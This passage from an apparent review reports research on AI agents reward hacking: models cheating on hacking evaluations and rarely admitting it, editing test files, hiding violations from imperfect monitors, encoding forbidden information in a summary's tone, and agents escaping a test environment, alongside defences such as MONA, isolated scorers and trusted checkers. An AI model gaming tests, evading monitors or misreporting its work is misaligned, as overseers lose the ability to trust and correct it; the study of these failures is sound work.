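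Cheating is more common in tests of hacking skill. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tried five frontier models on such tasks, and all five cheated. Most wouldn't admit it when the testers asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a larger study, covers 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 tasks. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent honestly. They mostly cheated by looking for the answer, for example by searching the web, rather than by altering the scorer.

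Telling the models not to cheat helped only partly. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest prompt included a list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. The tendency to cheat dropped from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test infrastructure, and four models cheated more than before.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), on the other hand, one sentence in the instructions was enough to stop the cheating. Agents had to write code for which the specification and a test contradicted each other. Two Claude models followed the specification, while five other models tried to pass the test and cheated in 88 percent of the episodes. When the instructions stated whether the specification or the test had priority, no model cheated or edited the test file in 280 episodes. This may have worked because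 the agents could finish honestly by leaving the test failing and reporting the conflict, while an agent that can't solve a hacking task can only report failure.

Agents that cheat sometimes say so in their final reports, but not often enough for a developer to rely on those reports to find all the cheating. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers 44 model versions, estimates that agents mentioned the conflict in about 83 percent of the final reports from honest episodes and 51 percent of those from episodes with cheating.

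### When breaking a rule pays

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that this kind of behaviour is what the training should be expected to produce. The analysis concerns an agent that earns reward for accomplishing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it violating a safety rule. Suppose the mission succeeds with probability $q_1$ if the agent violates the rule and $q_0$ if it doesn't. With a reward $M$ for success, a penalty $P$ and a probability $d$ of getting caught, the violation pays if

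$$q_1 M - dP > q_0 M$$

Suppose success is worth 10 and the penalty for a detected violation is 10. An agent that follows the rule succeeds half the time and averages 5. An agent that breaks it succeeds nine times out of ten and averages 9 before penalties. If the monitor catches clumsy violations 60 percent of the time, an agent that commits them averages $9 - 6 = 3$, which is worse than following the rule. If it catches subtle violations 2 percent of the time, an agent that commits them averages $9 - 0.2 = 8.8$, which is better than following the rule.

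Suppose that of every 100 attempts early in training, 50 respect the rule, 45 break it clumsily and 5 break it subtly. The monitor flags about 27 of the 100. If training continues until the agent always does what earns the most reward, all 100 attempts will break the rule subtly. The monitor will flag 2, so anyone who watches only the flags will wrongly think that safety has improved enormously.

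Baum argues that more training can make an agent less safe by teaching it to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what people want. Separate alignment training may not fix this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to respect the rules only during alignment training. Models that behave well in conversation but badly as agents, like the one MacDiarmid and colleagues trained, fit this pattern. Better monitors help, but Baum expects them to lead to a contest with the agent, in which a single loss could be too harmful to accept if the agent is capable enough.

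If training raised the honest success rate from 50 to 90 percent, however, respecting the rule would earn an average reward of 9, more than even subtle violations would. So the danger is greatest on tasks that are very hard or impossible to do within the rules. This argument is about incentives, but how fast a real model would follow them depends on which violations it happens to try.

Baum similarly argues that training can reinforce an agent's excuses even if the reward never evaluates its reasoning. When an agent reasons that "this rule doesn't apply here" and earns more reward by breaking the rule, the update reinforces the reasoning along with the action. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports this effect. A judge model read the reasoning of models in training and scored from 1 to 5 how far it was a search for excuses. On every task, excuses became more common as training went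 on, and the models used them to justify behaviour that contradicted their written principles. The agents in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* made the same kind of excuse, for instance calling the tests "the source of truth".

A bigger penalty is the obvious response. In the example, it takes a penalty of more than 200 to make subtle violations unprofitable. But *TAP* (2026) points out that GRPO largely cancels the increase, because it divides by the spread of the rewards. If seven of eight attempts earn 1 and the eighth gets caught and loses $P$, its advantage is

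$$A = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$$

whether $P$ is 10 or 1,000. *TAP* tested this on agents that could either act at once or check first whether an action was safe. After the researchers multiplied the negative rewards by 4 or 8, most of the risky episodes still ended in a violation, and the agents still rarely checked.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) compares penalties with two alternatives. Take a task that nobody can solve, where success would earn a reward of 1 and giving up earns 0. Suppose the effort of cheating reduces the agent's return by 0.05, hiding the cheating reduces it by another 0.1, and a detected cheat forfeits its reward. If the monitor catches open cheating 90 percent of the time and hidden cheating 20 percent of the time, the expected return is $1 - 0.9 - 0.05 = 0.05$ for open cheating and $1 - 0.2 - 0.15 = 0.65$ for hidden cheating, so the penalty makes hiding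 the best choice.

One alternative is to reward the agent for reporting that a task is impossible. In this example the reward has to be at least 0.65, so an agent facing a solvable but laborious task might earn more by declaring it impossible. The other alternative is to give cheating no reward, whether or not it is caught. Cheating then takes effort and earns nothing, and hiding it takes more effort. But this requires a scorer that doesn't give credit for cheating in the first place.

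### MONA: looking one step ahead

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to remove the incentive without having to detect anything. In *MONA*, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, the agent picks the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the ordinary reward for that step alone, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. As in decoupled approval, the agent gains nothing now by preparing to cheat later. But the overseer here rates the action the agent takes, so the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer in that step.

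The clearest case of tampering in the experiments is a gridworld with two blocks, a hole and a camera. Pushing a block into the hole earns 1, and the episode ends when the camera detects it. An agent trained in the ordinary way pushed one block in front of the camera, then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent scored once, as intended. Its overseer's estimates came from a policy that already did the task properly. When the researchers added noise to these estimates, the agent had to look more than one step ahead to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they found a horizon long enough for the task but too short for tampering.

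In the second experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward for passing those tests. Another model rated whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but trivial to pass. MONA training didn't reinforce writing such tests, because the reward for the code didn't count toward the step where the agent wrote the tests. The MONA agent scored lower than the ordinarily trained agent on the observed reward but higher on a hidden set of good tests.

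In the third experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Nationality always predicted the right answer in the artificial data, cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary, while the MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality. The penalty may not have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign and rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still concealed it. They suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

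MONA gives up some performance almost by definition, because it doesn't maximise total reward. In the loan task, the designers wanted the agent to forgo the reward it lost. But MONA would also miss an excellent strategy if the overseer couldn't see its value. The researchers doubt that it would have found AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts. They don't recommend the method for present systems.

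The approval must also come from judgement, not from results. The researchers tried replacing the overseer with a frozen copy of the model, which finished each loan application, and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy, and the cheating returned. MONA also doesn't help with a cheat that fits into one step, such as writing code that hard-codes the expected answers.

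### Which earlier designs carry over

Keeping the scorer out of the agent's reach is the defence that applies most directly to language-model agents. A developer can run the tests on a separate machine after the agent has finished, using a copy the agent never had access to. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight flaws that recur in agent benchmarks and turned them into a checklist for designers. Isolation prevents an agent from editing the tests, but the agent can still game them. The isolation also has to withstand agents that are good at breaking into computers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security evaluation. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's doubt that a locked reward function would stay locked now looks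 well founded.

Scoring finished work again with a trusted checker also works for language-model agents, at least where such a checker exists. In *OPAL* (2026), agents had to make computer-checked mathematical proofs take less computation to check. One agent replaced a proof with a placeholder, which took almost no computation to check but left the theorem unproved. With a strict set of checks, 26 of 30 episodes produced an accepted result. Without the checks, 27 did, but the strict checks would have rejected 13 of those results. Strict checking accepted no fabricated results by construction, because the same checks determined what counted as fabricated. The number of genuine improvements is therefore more informative, and it was 26 with the checks and 14 without them. The experiment didn't train agents on the checked scores, so it can't show whether training would teach them to get past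 the checker.

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) brought a trusted checker into training. The checker reads the internal activity of a coding model, and Qu built it on an early version of the model without showing it any of the model's own hacks. It could still detect hacking after reinforcement learning had made hacking more common. Training with its guidance produced less hacking and more honest successes than training without it. However, an agent can learn to exploit the errors of a fixed checker, just as it can with a frozen reward model.

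Filtering is harder to transfer. The simplest version discards any attempt that a monitor flags. In the example with the safety rule, honest attempts that survive the filter average 5 and dishonest ones average 9, assuming that successful violations are no easier to catch than failed ones. Training on the survivors would therefore favour violations of both kinds, including the clumsy ones that a penalty would have discouraged.

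In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) present GRAFT, a method that lets the model learn from the flagged attempts, but only in a designated set of extra parameters, which the developer removes after training. Removing these parameters also got rid of hacks that the monitor had missed. Presumably the extra parameters had already learned to hack, so the rest of the network had little to learn from the undetected hacks. The experiments used small models and simple monitors.

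MCVL's forecasts would make a more careful filter, but they already took a lot of computation for simulated robots. For a large language model, each check would mean training two copies of the model, running both on a sample of tasks, and comparing them with a trusted scorer. A developer might be able to do this once for a whole batch of suspicious attempts, but could hardly do it for each one.

MONA directly tested approval of single steps, but its language-model agents took only two steps per episode. In longer tasks, developers would again have to choose steps large enough for an overseer to judge but too small to contain a whole cheat. The evidence for decoupled approval still comes from agents that pushed blocks around a simulated room. If it were used with a coding agent, the overseer would have to rate changes to the program that nobody had made or run.
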